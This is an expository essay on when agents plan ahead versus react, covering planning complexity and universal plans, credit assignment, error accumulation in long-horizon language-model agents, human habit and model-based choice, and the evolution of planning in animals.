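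The sceptic can always explain a known result by adding another reaction. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, offers a way to judge when this is reasonable. If a single mechanism produces all the behaviour, as when an insect turns towards light, talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing. Such talk becomes useful when an animal responds to many cues in many ways, and the cases have in common only what the animal is trying to get. The sceptic then needs a separate reaction for each case and can't predict what the animal will do in the next one.

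Heyes and Dickinson argue that anyone who credits an animal with beliefs should also say which results would make them withdraw the claim, because people readily see purposes even in sunflowers that turn to the sun.

Passing these tests also does not show that an animal thinks about its reasons. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes people who start running when they see the last bus about to leave. They clearly have a purpose, but may not know whether they are running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver notice them and wait. Butterfill thinks that rats and dogs act purposively in this way, without being aware of reasons as reasons.

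As Okasha points out, if one animal really acted from beliefs and desires and another behaved exactly as if it did in every possible situation, no experiment of this kind could tell them apart. But rats and chicks differ in how they behave when experimenters change what an action does or what its outcome is worth, and the tests measure those differences.

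## Why does looking ahead cost more than reacting?

A rat that presses a lever because it wants the food has to combine what it knows about pressing with how much it values the food now. A rat that presses out of habit skips this step, and bacteria and thermostats never take it. Skipping it may reduce the computation each decision takes, or the memory the system needs. Reactions may also be easier to learn or evolve, and mistakes may disrupt them less. A system that gains in one of these ways can lose in another.

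### Computation

A thermostat makes one comparison each time it checks the room. A planner that looks d moves ahead, with b options at each move, has bᵈ sequences to compare. With 4 options and 14 moves, that is 268,435,456 sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need about four and a half minutes, and looking six moves further ahead would take almost 13 days.

Good methods avoid much of this work. The five-by-five board allows 65,536 sequences of eight moves, but working backwards from the goal meant marking only 20 cells, because so many sequences pass through the same ones. But the number of states can also grow very quickly. Each relevant yes-or-no fact doubles it, so a building with 30 light switches has over a billion states.

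Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, asked how hard planning is in a very simple language. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has conditions that must hold beforehand and a list of facts it changes. For example, to move block C from block A to the table, C must be on A and have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, C is on the table and A is clear. Describing a problem with three blocks this way takes 12 facts and 18 actions.

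Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved it.

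Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc slightly more than doubles the minimum number of moves, so a stack of twenty takes at least 1,048,575.

A computer can check whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To find out whether 1,000 steps are enough, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether 500 steps can reach that state and another 500 can reach the goal from there. It splits each half the same way until it reaches single steps. It stores only about ten halfway points at once, but it may repeat the same work an astronomical number of times.

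This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some planning problems are this hard. Stacking blocks is easy because an agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but an agent often doesn't need it. Bylander also cites his own finding that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about which problems come up.

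Bylander points out that the result holds whether the planner is deliberative or reactive, so reacting does not avoid the difficulty. A reactive system will get some cases of a hard problem wrong unless something has worked out the answers beforehand.

Reacting still takes less time at the moment of decision, and sometimes only that moment matters. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so if a child steps into the road, a driver who spends a second comparing options may have no good ones left.

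### Memory, and the argument over universal plans

Early robot builders put most of their effort into planning. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot, in the late 1960s, and the language Bylander later studied came from Shakey's planning program. The magazine Creative Computing (1977) described how Shakey was told to push a box off a platform. It had no arm and could not reach the box from the floor, so it found a ramp, pushed it up to the platform, rolled up and pushed the box off. Pushing the ramp did nothing to the box, so a robot that took only steps with an immediate benefit would not have done it. But Shakey was slow, and it worked in specially prepared rooms with a few large, plain objects.

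In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that used layers of simple behaviour instead of a central plan. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could sense. All the layers ran at once, so the robot could dodge a passing person without first revising a map.

Marcel Schoppers wanted the speed of reactions without giving up planning. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he proposed that, before the robot set off, a planner should prepare reactions for every situation it could anticipate. He imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered about knocking them over. An ordinary plan fails as soon as the baby moves a block, but a robot with a universal plan looks at where the blocks are now and carries on from there.

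The Stanford computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such a plan would usually be too big to store. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ combinations of readings, so a table of reactions needs 1,048,576 entries for 20 sensors and over a billion for 30.

Perhaps a clever circuit could produce the right reactions without storing them one by one. Ginsberg answered with a counting argument:

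1. Suppose the robot only has to decide whether to act. Each of the 2ⁿ situations then needs a yes or a no, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables.
2. Each gate in the circuit takes two inputs, so there are 16 types of gate. A circuit with g gates can therefore take at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ forms.
3. Two different tables can't share a circuit, so if g is small, there are not enough circuits for all the tables.

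He concluded that a typical table for n sensors needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. This is too high, since for 20 sensors his own formula gives about 31,000 gates, not a million. But by his formula the number of gates nearly doubles with each added sensor, so the objection still holds.

The argument assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the right reactions follow no pattern. David Chapman challenged these assumptions in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He pointed out that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because real images have a great deal of structure.

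Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! (362,880) arrangements, and he thought it impractical to specify an action for each. In one day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks using a decision-making circuit of only 152 gates. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

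Blockhead tracks a few marked points in the scene. It marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that one, it moves them to the table one at a time. It then puts the matching block in place, moves its first marker up one block and starts again. It never registers which blocks were in the way, so it treats a vast number of different arrangements as the same.

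Chapman denied that a related program, Pengi, was reactive, because its markers carry information from one moment to the next. Both programs are reactive in the sense used here, since neither predicts the results of its actions. A reactive system can have a little memory, as the methyl tags of *E. coli* show. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman described the program's activity as apparently planful, although it had no explicit model of its world.

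Blockhead's small size is slightly misleading, because its simulated vision gets the positions of the blocks straight from the program's data. Finding a block with a given letter takes work that the 152 gates don't do. Still, that work grows far more slowly than the number of arrangements, so Chapman's main point stands.

A more serious limit is that somebody already knew a method that works for every stack. Ginsberg doubted that such a method existed for the problem with the baby. If the baby keeps taking the first block while the builder fetches the second, the builder might carry both together or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is.

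Schoppers later reported in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that N blocks have about Nᴺ possible states, but the size of his universal plans grows only in proportion to N³. With ten blocks, Nᴺ is ten billion and N³ is a thousand. The plans are so much smaller because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if something is on the block you need, move it to the table" covers every pair of blocks, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule for each. A preference for an outcome can save memory in a similar way if it replaces many separate reactions.

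Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, then showed that structure is not always enough. They constructed a family of problems for which no universal plan can be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever possible, all at once, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. This holds even though no action in these problems ever makes a true fact false, and no solution needs an enormous number of steps.

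The task becomes trivial if either speed or small size is not required. A huge decision tree can check each fact in turn and then return the stored action. A small program can instead make a new plan at every step and output only the plan's first action. From outside it seems to be reacting, but it does a planner's work each time. It also has to find the shortest plan, or it may go back and forth without reaching the goal. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example in which a program that accepts longer plans switches the same fact on and off forever.

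Planning can take less memory than reacting because a planner stores how actions work and derives each response when it is needed, whereas a purely reactive system must store its responses in advance. The reactions for one goal in an orderly world may fit into 152 gates, but there may be too many to store if the goal keeps changing or the right response depends on many details at once.

### Learning from delayed results

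When a dog sits and immediately gets a biscuit, it has one recent action to connect with the result. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12 and played well after that. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose an agent on the board has no map and gets a reward only at the goal. It keeps a value for each cell, all zero at first, and after each move it adjusts the value of the cell it left towards that of the cell it entered. Even if it takes the same eight-move route every time, its first run changes only the value of the last cell before the goal. The second run also changes the value of the cell before that, and the value of the start does not change until the eighth run. On a 500-step route, this would take 500 runs. The agent can learn faster by keeping a fading record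 of the cells it has just visited and adjusting all their values when the reward comes, but this also raises the values of cells on detours that did not help.

Discounting makes distant results count for even less. With γ, the discount in the Bellman equation, set at 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.7 per cent. A reward of 100 at that distance is therefore worth less than a reward of 1 now. Raising γ to 0.999 keeps 61 per cent, but gives more weight to every other event along the way, so the agent needs more experience to separate the effect of one early action from luck.

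Natural selection favours reactions that bring quick benefits. When food is increasing, a cell that delays its next tumble benefits within seconds, and selection can build on even a slight tendency to do so. A predictive model brings no such benefit until the agent also has a goal and a way to use the model.

For distant goals, though, the planner may be easier to train. An agent learning a map can check its predictions after every move without waiting for a reward, because it sees at once where the move took it. Once the map is good enough, the agent can work out a 500-step route it has never travelled, while an agent learning reactions by trial and error has to reach the goal before it learns anything about how to get there.

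### Mistakes

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. With a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, an agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance, it does so 90 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can complete with a given chance of success, s. The number is about ln s / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50 per cent chance of success, 99 per cent accuracy allows about 69 steps and 99.9 per cent allows about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step lets the agent complete a task about ten times as long.

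They also tested language models on a task that needed no planning. Each model had a list of words with numbers attached. It received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested saw its accuracy fall below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Newer models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, and one of them completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

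Steps are not always independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that language models made errors on 3.1 per cent of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9 per cent of steps that followed an error. For the same number of mistakes, this clustering can make a perfect run more likely. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes over 100 runs of 100 steps each. If the mistakes are independent, about 37 runs will have none. If they come in ten bunches, each within a single run, at least 90 runs will have none.

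Agents can also do better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 language models chains of up to 20 linked office-software tasks. The pass rate on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than the pass rates on the separate tasks would predict if errors were independent. This may be partly because the chains had fewer necessary steps than their length suggests. The final check did not require every one of the 20 tasks, and half of the successful runs in the main analysis took no more than 14 calls to the software.

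The formula's most important assumption is that a single mistake ruins the whole task. Suppose an agent slips on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine slips out of ten. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves lasting damage, and the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though it slips as often as before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model in which errors enter, the agent may recover from them, and those that remain may cause failure. It similarly concludes that survival over a long run depends mainly on the rate of recovery.

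Pursuing a distant goal well also requires reacting, because repairing slips takes negative feedback. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (1987), Leslie Kaelbling wrote that a robot could follow a plan without checking the effects of its actions only when the task was simple and engineers had carefully prepared the surroundings.

Suppose one move in ten on the board fails and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that follows a fixed list of eight moves without checking its position reaches the goal only 43 per cent of the time, because the list has no extra moves to make up for a failure. An agent that checks its position after each attempt and steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest distance always reaches the goal, in about nine attempts on average. This second agent uses the results of planning, as the first does, but also reacts to where each attempt leaves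 it.

Errors can also build up in the prediction before the agent has done anything. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, its prediction for 14 steps ahead is completely right a little less than half the time. A common remedy is to plan several steps, take only the first and then plan again from the new situation. This keeps old prediction errors from piling up, but the agent has to search again at every step.

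Reactions avoid this problem because they start from what is present now. They do worse when the agent can't correct a mistake.

### When reacting is the cheaper design

In his 1989 reply to Ginsberg, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers compared stored reactions to a cache, a store of ready answers that saves time but takes up space. Whether a cache is worthwhile depends largely on how often the agent will use it. A woman who spends ten minutes working out the best route to a new job can use it on hundreds of mornings, but a tourist who will make the journey only once gains nothing by memorising it.

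Reacting is easier than looking ahead when similar situations recur, present signals are enough to choose a good response, and the agent can correct its mistakes as it goes. Keeping one's balance while walking is an example. Ginsberg himself accepted stored reactions for such tasks and for playing video games. He also thought it practical to prepare for all reasonably likely situations, as long as the agent could plan again when something unexpected happened.

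Looking ahead takes less effort relative to reacting when situations rarely repeat, the goal changes often, or useful first steps bring no benefit of their own, as when Shakey fetched the ramp. It is also more worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, provided the agent has time to think and a reliable model.

Many tasks require both reacting and looking ahead. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg found some common ground by distinguishing reactions meant to cover every situation from reactions that store the results of earlier planning for only some. Chapman was not hopeful about combining a conventional planner with a reactive system, because he thought the planner would still need too much computation and the reactions would still be too short-sighted.

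Robot builders went on to combine planning with reacting. In one such design, a robot sent to fetch something uses a map to plan a rough route, such as leaving the room, following the hall to the left and going in at the third door. The planner does not specify each turn of the wheels, and faster reactions keep the robot clear of walls and people. The robot needs to plan again only if it meets a problem those reactions can't handle, such as finding the third door locked.

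## Why do people who have goals so often act from habit?

People can plan, and many of their goals are distant enough to need planning. Yet Anna Salamon (2010) observed in *Humans are not automatically strategic* that people who state a goal seldom take the obvious steps towards it. They rarely ask exactly what they want to achieve, find out how others have achieved it, or try several methods and keep the best. Mostly they do what is habitual or convenient, or what merely feels connected with the goal. Her examples include people who take long training courses to earn more without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and two-finger typists who type for hours a day but never try a typing course.

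Salamon compares people who have goals but act from habit to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. He fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so we needn't suppose that he fears success. Similarly, she thinks that most ways of pursuing a goal work badly, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work well. She adds that reasoning only weakly affects motivation. For example, a visitor to a tall building may know that its glass floor is safe and still not want to step on it.

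Her essay offers examples but no measurements, and the examples can be interpreted differently. In a 2026 follow-up, chrislakin suspects that people are often pursuing something other than their stated goal. A man who says he wants to get fit, but chooses only activities that are fun and sociable, may be pursuing fun and company effectively. This explanation is harder to believe for the two-finger typist, who gains nothing obvious from typing slowly.

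### Two ways of choosing

Many psychologists and neuroscientists explain why people with goals often act from habit by proposing that two brain systems compete to control behaviour. The model-free system repeats actions that have worked before, using the values it has stored for them. The model-based system plans with a model of what each action would lead to, which takes more computation.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that when planning and habit favour different actions, the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. People often describe this rule as weighing the effort of planning against its benefits, but the original proposal compares uncertainty. Planning is uncertain because the brain can't compute everything, and the stored values behind habits are uncertain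 when they rest on little experience. A person should therefore plan in an unfamiliar situation and act from habit in a familiar one. This would explain why rats that had pressed a lever 500 times kept pressing after the food lost its value, without assuming that they disliked effort.

Other accounts do include a disadvantage of deliberating. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) treat this disadvantage as lost time. An animal that stops to think may choose better, but in that time it could have taken several quick habitual actions, each with a smaller reward.

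Uncertainty probably matters as well. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019) reports that people tended to plan more as a task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when uncertainty was also high.

### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to separate the two systems in people. In a later version with a space-travel story, the player first chooses between two spaceships. The left ship flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and the right ship does the reverse. On each planet the player then chooses between two aliens, each of which may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

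Trials are informative when a ship goes to the planet it visits less often. Suppose the player takes the left ship, lands on purple and gets treasure. A player who simply repeats rewarded choices will tend to take the left ship again, while one who uses a model of where each ship usually goes will tend to switch to the right ship, because it is more likely to reach purple.

| What happened after taking the left ship | Repeating what was rewarded | Planning with a model |
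|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | left again | left again |
| Usual planet, no treasure | switch | switch |
| Unusual planet, treasure | left again | switch |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | switch | left again |

People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers describe the mixture by a weight, w, where Q is the estimated value of a ship:

Q = w·Q(planned) + (1 − w)·Q(stored)

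A player with w = 1 relies entirely on planning, and one with w = 0 entirely on stored values.

A low w means that a player makes little use of a model in the task, which is not quite the same as acting from habit. A model-free player still follows rewards and may be trying to win, whereas a habit persists even when its outcome has lost its value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the link between habits and model-free learning tenuous.

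Planning needs mental capacity that other tasks also use. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment by Ross Otto and colleagues in which players sometimes had to remember two numbers, and how large each looked on the screen, while choosing. On those trials they relied heavily on stored values and showed almost no sign of planning.

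### Do people plan when it pays?

If planning takes effort, people should plan only when it improves their results enough to justify that effort. In the original two-step task, planning brings almost no benefit. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players with every mixture of habit and planning, and those who planned more did not earn more.

Part of the reason is that the choice of ship matters so little. Suppose the best alien on the red planet gives treasure 60 per cent of the time and the best on purple 40 per cent. The left ship then gives a 54 per cent chance of treasure (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) and the right ship 46 per cent. Because either ship may fly to the wrong planet, a difference of 20 percentage points between the planets becomes only 8 between the ships. Every alien's chance of giving treasure also stays between 25 and 75 per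 cent, and with two aliens on each planet, both planets usually have a fairly good one. These chances drift slowly enough for stored values to stay fairly accurate. A single win or loss also reveals little about an alien's chances, so even the planner works from poor estimates.

Changing any one of these features made little difference in the simulations, but changing all five made the link between planning and earnings about 230 times as strong. In the new version, each ship always flies to the same planet, each planet has one alien, and the number of points the alien gives or takes away changes quickly. Each trial offers one of two pairs of ships. A planner who finds a rich planet with a ship from one pair knows at once which ship to take from the other pair, whereas a player who relies on stored values has to learn about each ship separately.

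Kool and colleagues then gave about 400 people one of the two versions of the task. In the original version, how much people planned had no clear relation to their earnings (a correlation of 0.10). In the new one the correlation was 0.55, and the fitted line predicted 0.58 points a trial for someone who never planned and 1.25 for someone who always did. People also planned more in the new version, where the median w, the weight given to planning, was 0.48, compared with 0.27 in the original. They may have noticed that planning earned them more points, but the new version also differed in other ways. Perhaps the threat of losing points alone made them think harder.

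Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested this by changing the stakes. A signal before each trial told players whether rewards would be worth the usual amount or five times as much. Players planned more for high stakes in the new version, but not in the original. If large rewards simply made people think harder, planning should have increased in both. Daw's rule does not predict this result either, since multiplying a reward by five does not make either system's estimates more certain.

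*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) raises the possibility that what looks like weighing costs and benefits is a much simpler process. Each time people take an action in a situation, they become slightly more likely to repeat it there, so over time their choices depend less on planning. This may explain a gradual shift towards habit, but it does not easily explain why people planned more on individual trials with high stakes, because the number of past repetitions was the same whatever the stakes.

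Any theory in which people weigh the value of planning also has to avoid a regress, because people who had to plan in order to decide whether to plan would save no effort. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest in their 2018 chapter that the brain learns from past results how well each strategy has worked in a given kind of task, and subtracts a fixed penalty for planning. The decision to plan would then depend on stored values.

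A lack of practice and feedback might explain Salamon's most puzzling examples. Comparing salaries takes a few hours and can affect decades of income, so anyone who weighed the effort against the benefit well would do it. But most people choose a career only a few times and never find out what they would have earned in another, whereas players in the 2016 experiment chose a ship 125 times and saw the result each time. People therefore have little chance to learn that planning a career is worth the effort, although no experiment described above tests whether this is why they don't plan.

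### Why mental effort has a price

People also avoid mental effort when nothing is at stake. In 2010, Kool and colleagues let people choose between tasks that needed different amounts of concentration. In a typical version, players who draw from one deck must often switch between two easy judgements, such as whether a number is odd and whether it is greater than five. The other deck rarely requires a switch, and people come to prefer it. They will do demanding tasks if they are paid enough, so inability alone does not explain why they avoid such tasks.

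On one view, concentrating on a card is unpleasant because concentration and self-control draw on a limited resource that runs down with use, much as a muscle tires. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues made this view popular, but when 23 laboratories repeated one of the standard experiments in 2016, the average effect was close to zero. Working memory, which people need for planning, can hold only a few things at once, but using it doesn't necessarily use anything up.

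Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that mental effort feels unpleasant because it keeps the mind from doing other things. On this view, homework should feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room. The theory less easily explains why people in a laboratory, with nothing better to do, avoid the more demanding of two card decks. They might prefer to daydream, or the brain might attach a fixed amount of unpleasantness to effort because weighing the alternatives each time would itself take effort.

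A third explanation is that demanding tasks interfere with each other when they need the same parts of the brain. A waiter can add up a bill while walking, but he will make mistakes if he tries to memorise an order while adding. People would then have to limit themselves to one or two such tasks at a time, however much energy the brain had. This fits well with Kurzban's view, because concentrating on one thing means giving up another only if the mind can't do both at once.

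### Remembering a goal in advance or when needed

Keeping a goal in mind takes effort even when there is no problem to solve. The psychologist Todd Braver distinguishes proactive control, in which a person holds the goal in mind in advance so that she is ready to act on it, from reactive control, in which she lets it go and retrieves it when something prompts her. A woman who has to post a letter on her way home can keep repeating "postbox" to herself, or she can rely on the sight of the postbox to remind her. Relying on the sight of it leaves her free to think about other things, but it fails if she takes a street without a postbox.

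A person can use reactive control in this sense without her behaviour being reactive. If seeing a postbox reminds her to post a letter, she may still post it because of what posting it will bring about.

One test shows letters in pairs. Participants press one button if an A is followed by an X and another button for every other pair. Since X usually follows A, people who hold the A in mind get ready for an X and tend to press the wrong button when a different letter appears. People who wait for the second letter avoid that mistake, but when an X appears after some other letter, they have to recall what came before it and are more likely to press the wrong button.

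In 2009 Christopher Chatham, Michael Frank and Yuko Munakata gave a children's version of this test to three-and-a-half-year-olds and eight-year-olds. They also measured the children's pupils, which widen with mental effort. The eight-year-olds prepared during the wait, as adults do. The younger children responded to events as they came and recalled the first item only when they needed it. The comparison suggests that children at first recall goals only when they need them and later learn to keep them in mind in advance, but two age groups aren't enough to show when the change happens or how gradual it is.

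Planning seems to develop later still. Kool and colleagues report that Johannes Decker and colleagues found almost no sign of it in children who played the original two-step task, and more in adolescents and adults. But planning barely raises earnings in that version of the task, so the children lost little by not planning.

### Stubborn goals

People also have the opposite tendency, to stick to a goal they would do better to drop. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that this can be efficient too. Commitment begins before people have put anything into a goal, so the usual explanation, that they hate to waste what they have already put in, cannot fully explain it. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal after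 learning the requirements, although they had not yet done anything towards it.

Choosing a goal saves computation because a person can then ignore the alternatives. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can walk through the shop without considering every other meal. In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, people worked step by step towards one goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives changed. The further they got, the less they noticed about the alternatives, and the most committed people were the worst at reporting what those alternatives had looked like. Participants still noticed when their own goal lost value, and they were more likely to give it up after such a loss than after an equal improvement in an alternative.

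Ignoring alternatives can also protect a decision from temptation. A cook who thinks in the morning that a takeaway would be a poor choice may find it very appealing when she walks past the shop, hungry, at seven in the evening. If she has stopped considering other dinners, she is less likely to make a change she will regret.

People committed to a goal can still be flexible about how they reach it. If the nearest shop has no lasagne sheets, a cook set on lasagne may drive across town for them instead of making a curry. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to choose their goal from stored values and then plan how to reach it. A single action can therefore combine a goal chosen by habit with a planned route. In Salamon's account, by contrast, people have a goal but don't plan how to reach it. The setting may partly explain the difference, because an experiment presents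 a few clear routes, while an aspiring comedian has to discover the routes himself.

Someone who stops looking at alternatives saves effort but will miss some that are better. Holton and colleagues expect commitment to be most useful where there are many alternatives, information is hard to get, or temptation is likely. They leave open whether people actually become more stubborn in those conditions and less so elsewhere.

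## When does evolution favour planning and preferences over reflexes?

People can alternate between habit and planning because their brains can do both. But brains use a lot of energy, and many animals live well with very little brain tissue. A lineage should therefore evolve the ability to plan only where planning helps its members survive and breed more than reactions that use less energy would. That depends partly on the animal's surroundings and partly on its motives, since foreseeing two outcomes doesn't help an animal that can't judge which is better.

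### A prey animal on a grid

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal crossing a 15-by-15 grid to a safe place while a predator hunted it. The shortest route takes 14 moves. The predator doesn't plan. It heads straight for the prey, or for a place where the prey might be hiding, 75% of the time, and otherwise moves at random. It moves two cells on half its turns, so on average it is 1.5 times as fast as the prey.

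Some of the prey could plan. Before every move, they simulated sequences of their own moves and the predator's responses, using the same general method as the game-playing program AlphaZero, and favoured the move with the best simulated outcome. If they couldn't see the predator, they planned for a sample of the places where it might be. Mugan and MacIver varied the amount of planning from 1 simulated state to 5,000. With 5,000 states, the prey could check every option only about six moves ahead, because four possible directions per move make 4⁶, or 4,096, six-move sequences.

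Other prey acted from habit. Each had a collection of complete routes that had brought the best planner to safety. It picked one, tending to prefer those that had worked well for it, and followed the route to the end whatever the predator did.

In the first simulation the board was empty, like open water, and the prey could see only one to five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from extra planning. Yet at every visual range, prey that followed old routes by habit did about as well as prey that planned the most, because successful prey nearly always kept close to the edge of the board, as many real animals do when they sense danger.

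In the second simulation, Mugan and MacIver added obstacles that blocked movement and sight, but the prey could see the rest of the board. They generated 20 boards at each of ten levels of clutter. With few obstacles or many, they again found no significant difference between habit and planning. Planning was clearly better at intermediate levels, which by their formula means about 18 to 33 obstacles on the 225-cell board.

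Boards with moderate clutter have open patches next to places to hide. A planning prey might slip behind an obstacle and move back and forth there, out of sight, or lure the predator to one side before running for safety on the other. The best route depended on what the predator did next, and a prey following a fixed route couldn't adjust. In dense clutter the successful routes were again much alike, so the prey had little to decide.

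Planning also required seeing far ahead. On the boards where successful routes varied most, Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to five cells or fewer. A planning prey then did no better than a habit-driven prey with a full view, because it often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes.

Another version of the prey acted from habit in poorly connected parts of the board, such as edges and corridors, and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. It survived about as often as a prey that planned at every move. An animal might therefore get most of the benefit of planning while planning much less often, provided it can tell when to start.

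### Planning against a fixed route

The simulated prey had a complete map of the board and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Real prey have to learn both and will make mistakes, so the results probably exaggerate how well planning works. The habits also had an unrealistic advantage, because they were copied from the planner's successes and included routes that an animal without foresight might never have discovered. Mugan and MacIver did this deliberately, so that any difference in survival would not come from a difference in what the prey had learned beforehand.

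A more serious limit is that the habit-driven prey, once it has set off, ignores the predator. Most reactive animals don't behave like this. A rabbit that sees a fox coming from the left can run to the right without predicting anything. On a familiar board, a prey could in principle store a response for each combination of its own position and the predator's. That would take at most 225 × 225, or 50,625, responses, and with the right ones the prey would do as well as a perfect planner whenever the predator was in view. Mugan and MacIver did not test such a prey.

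The results show that, in the right surroundings, revising a route as the predator moves is better than sticking to a memorised one, but not that simulating the future is better than a good set of reactions. Planning probably has an advantage over reactions for an animal that travels, because a table of 50,625 responses is useless once the obstacles are in different places, whereas a planner needs only a new map.

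### From water to land

Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Light travels much further through air than through water, and Mugan and MacIver estimate that visual range increased about a hundredfold. A fish that spots a predator may have about a second to act, while an animal on land can have a hundred times as long, which is enough to compare several escape routes.

The distribution of the Mauthner cell among living animals fits this account. This specialised nerve cell makes the escape responses of fish extremely quick. Amphibians also have it, but reptiles, birds and mammals do not, perhaps because reacting at very short range matters less on land.

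Mugan and MacIver compared their boards with real habitats using lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are spread through a landscape. Planning had a clear advantage over habit on boards with lacunarity similar to that of land habitats. They found no significant difference on boards that resembled coral reefs, salt marshes, or a seabed with small patches of seagrass. The advantage on land came mainly from patchy boards, similar to savanna, and would be small in thick forest or on an open plain.

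The boards match habitats only loosely. In the collected measurements, land habitats had average lacunarities between 0.23 and 1.35, and reefs, marshes and dense seagrass had values between 0.12 and 0.49. These ranges overlap, so some reefs are as patchy by this measure as some land. Such a reef might favour planning if the water were clear enough.

Mugan and MacIver mention animals that only partly fit their account. Groupers, which hunt with moray eels, and triggerfish both hunt in ways that go beyond stereotyped reactions. Among invertebrates, Mugan and MacIver consider the evidence for planning best in jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp eyes, which supports the emphasis on vision. But cephalopods live in the sea, so life on land can't be necessary for planning.

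Fish navigation is a further difficulty for Mugan and MacIver's argument. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024), many fish can reach a goal from different starting points and take new routes and short cuts. Damage to their equivalent of the hippocampus, which mammals use to find their way, badly impairs this ability. Mugan and MacIver accept that fish have maps and rightly point out that an animal can use a map for things other than planning. But taking a new short cut is one of the tasks where a map and some planning would help most. Their argument is more convincing if it covers only encounters with predators, when a fish has no time to think.

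The timing is also uncertain. Osvath and Johansson think it improbable that the first land vertebrates could plan, because amphibians, their nearest living equivalents, still have brains much like those of fish. The common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals, which could live and breed away from water, didn't appear until about 60 million years after the first vertebrates came ashore. Even then, being able to see far doesn't seem to have been enough for planning to evolve. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan than there is for birds and mammals.

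Osvath and Johansson place more emphasis on warm-bloodedness. A bird or mammal has at least 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same size and eats roughly ten times as much food. It can also travel much further, including at night and in cold weather. Such an animal benefits greatly from remembering where food tends to be and comparing possible trips before it sets out. On this hypothesis, the extra neurons helped the animal find the extra food needed to sustain them.

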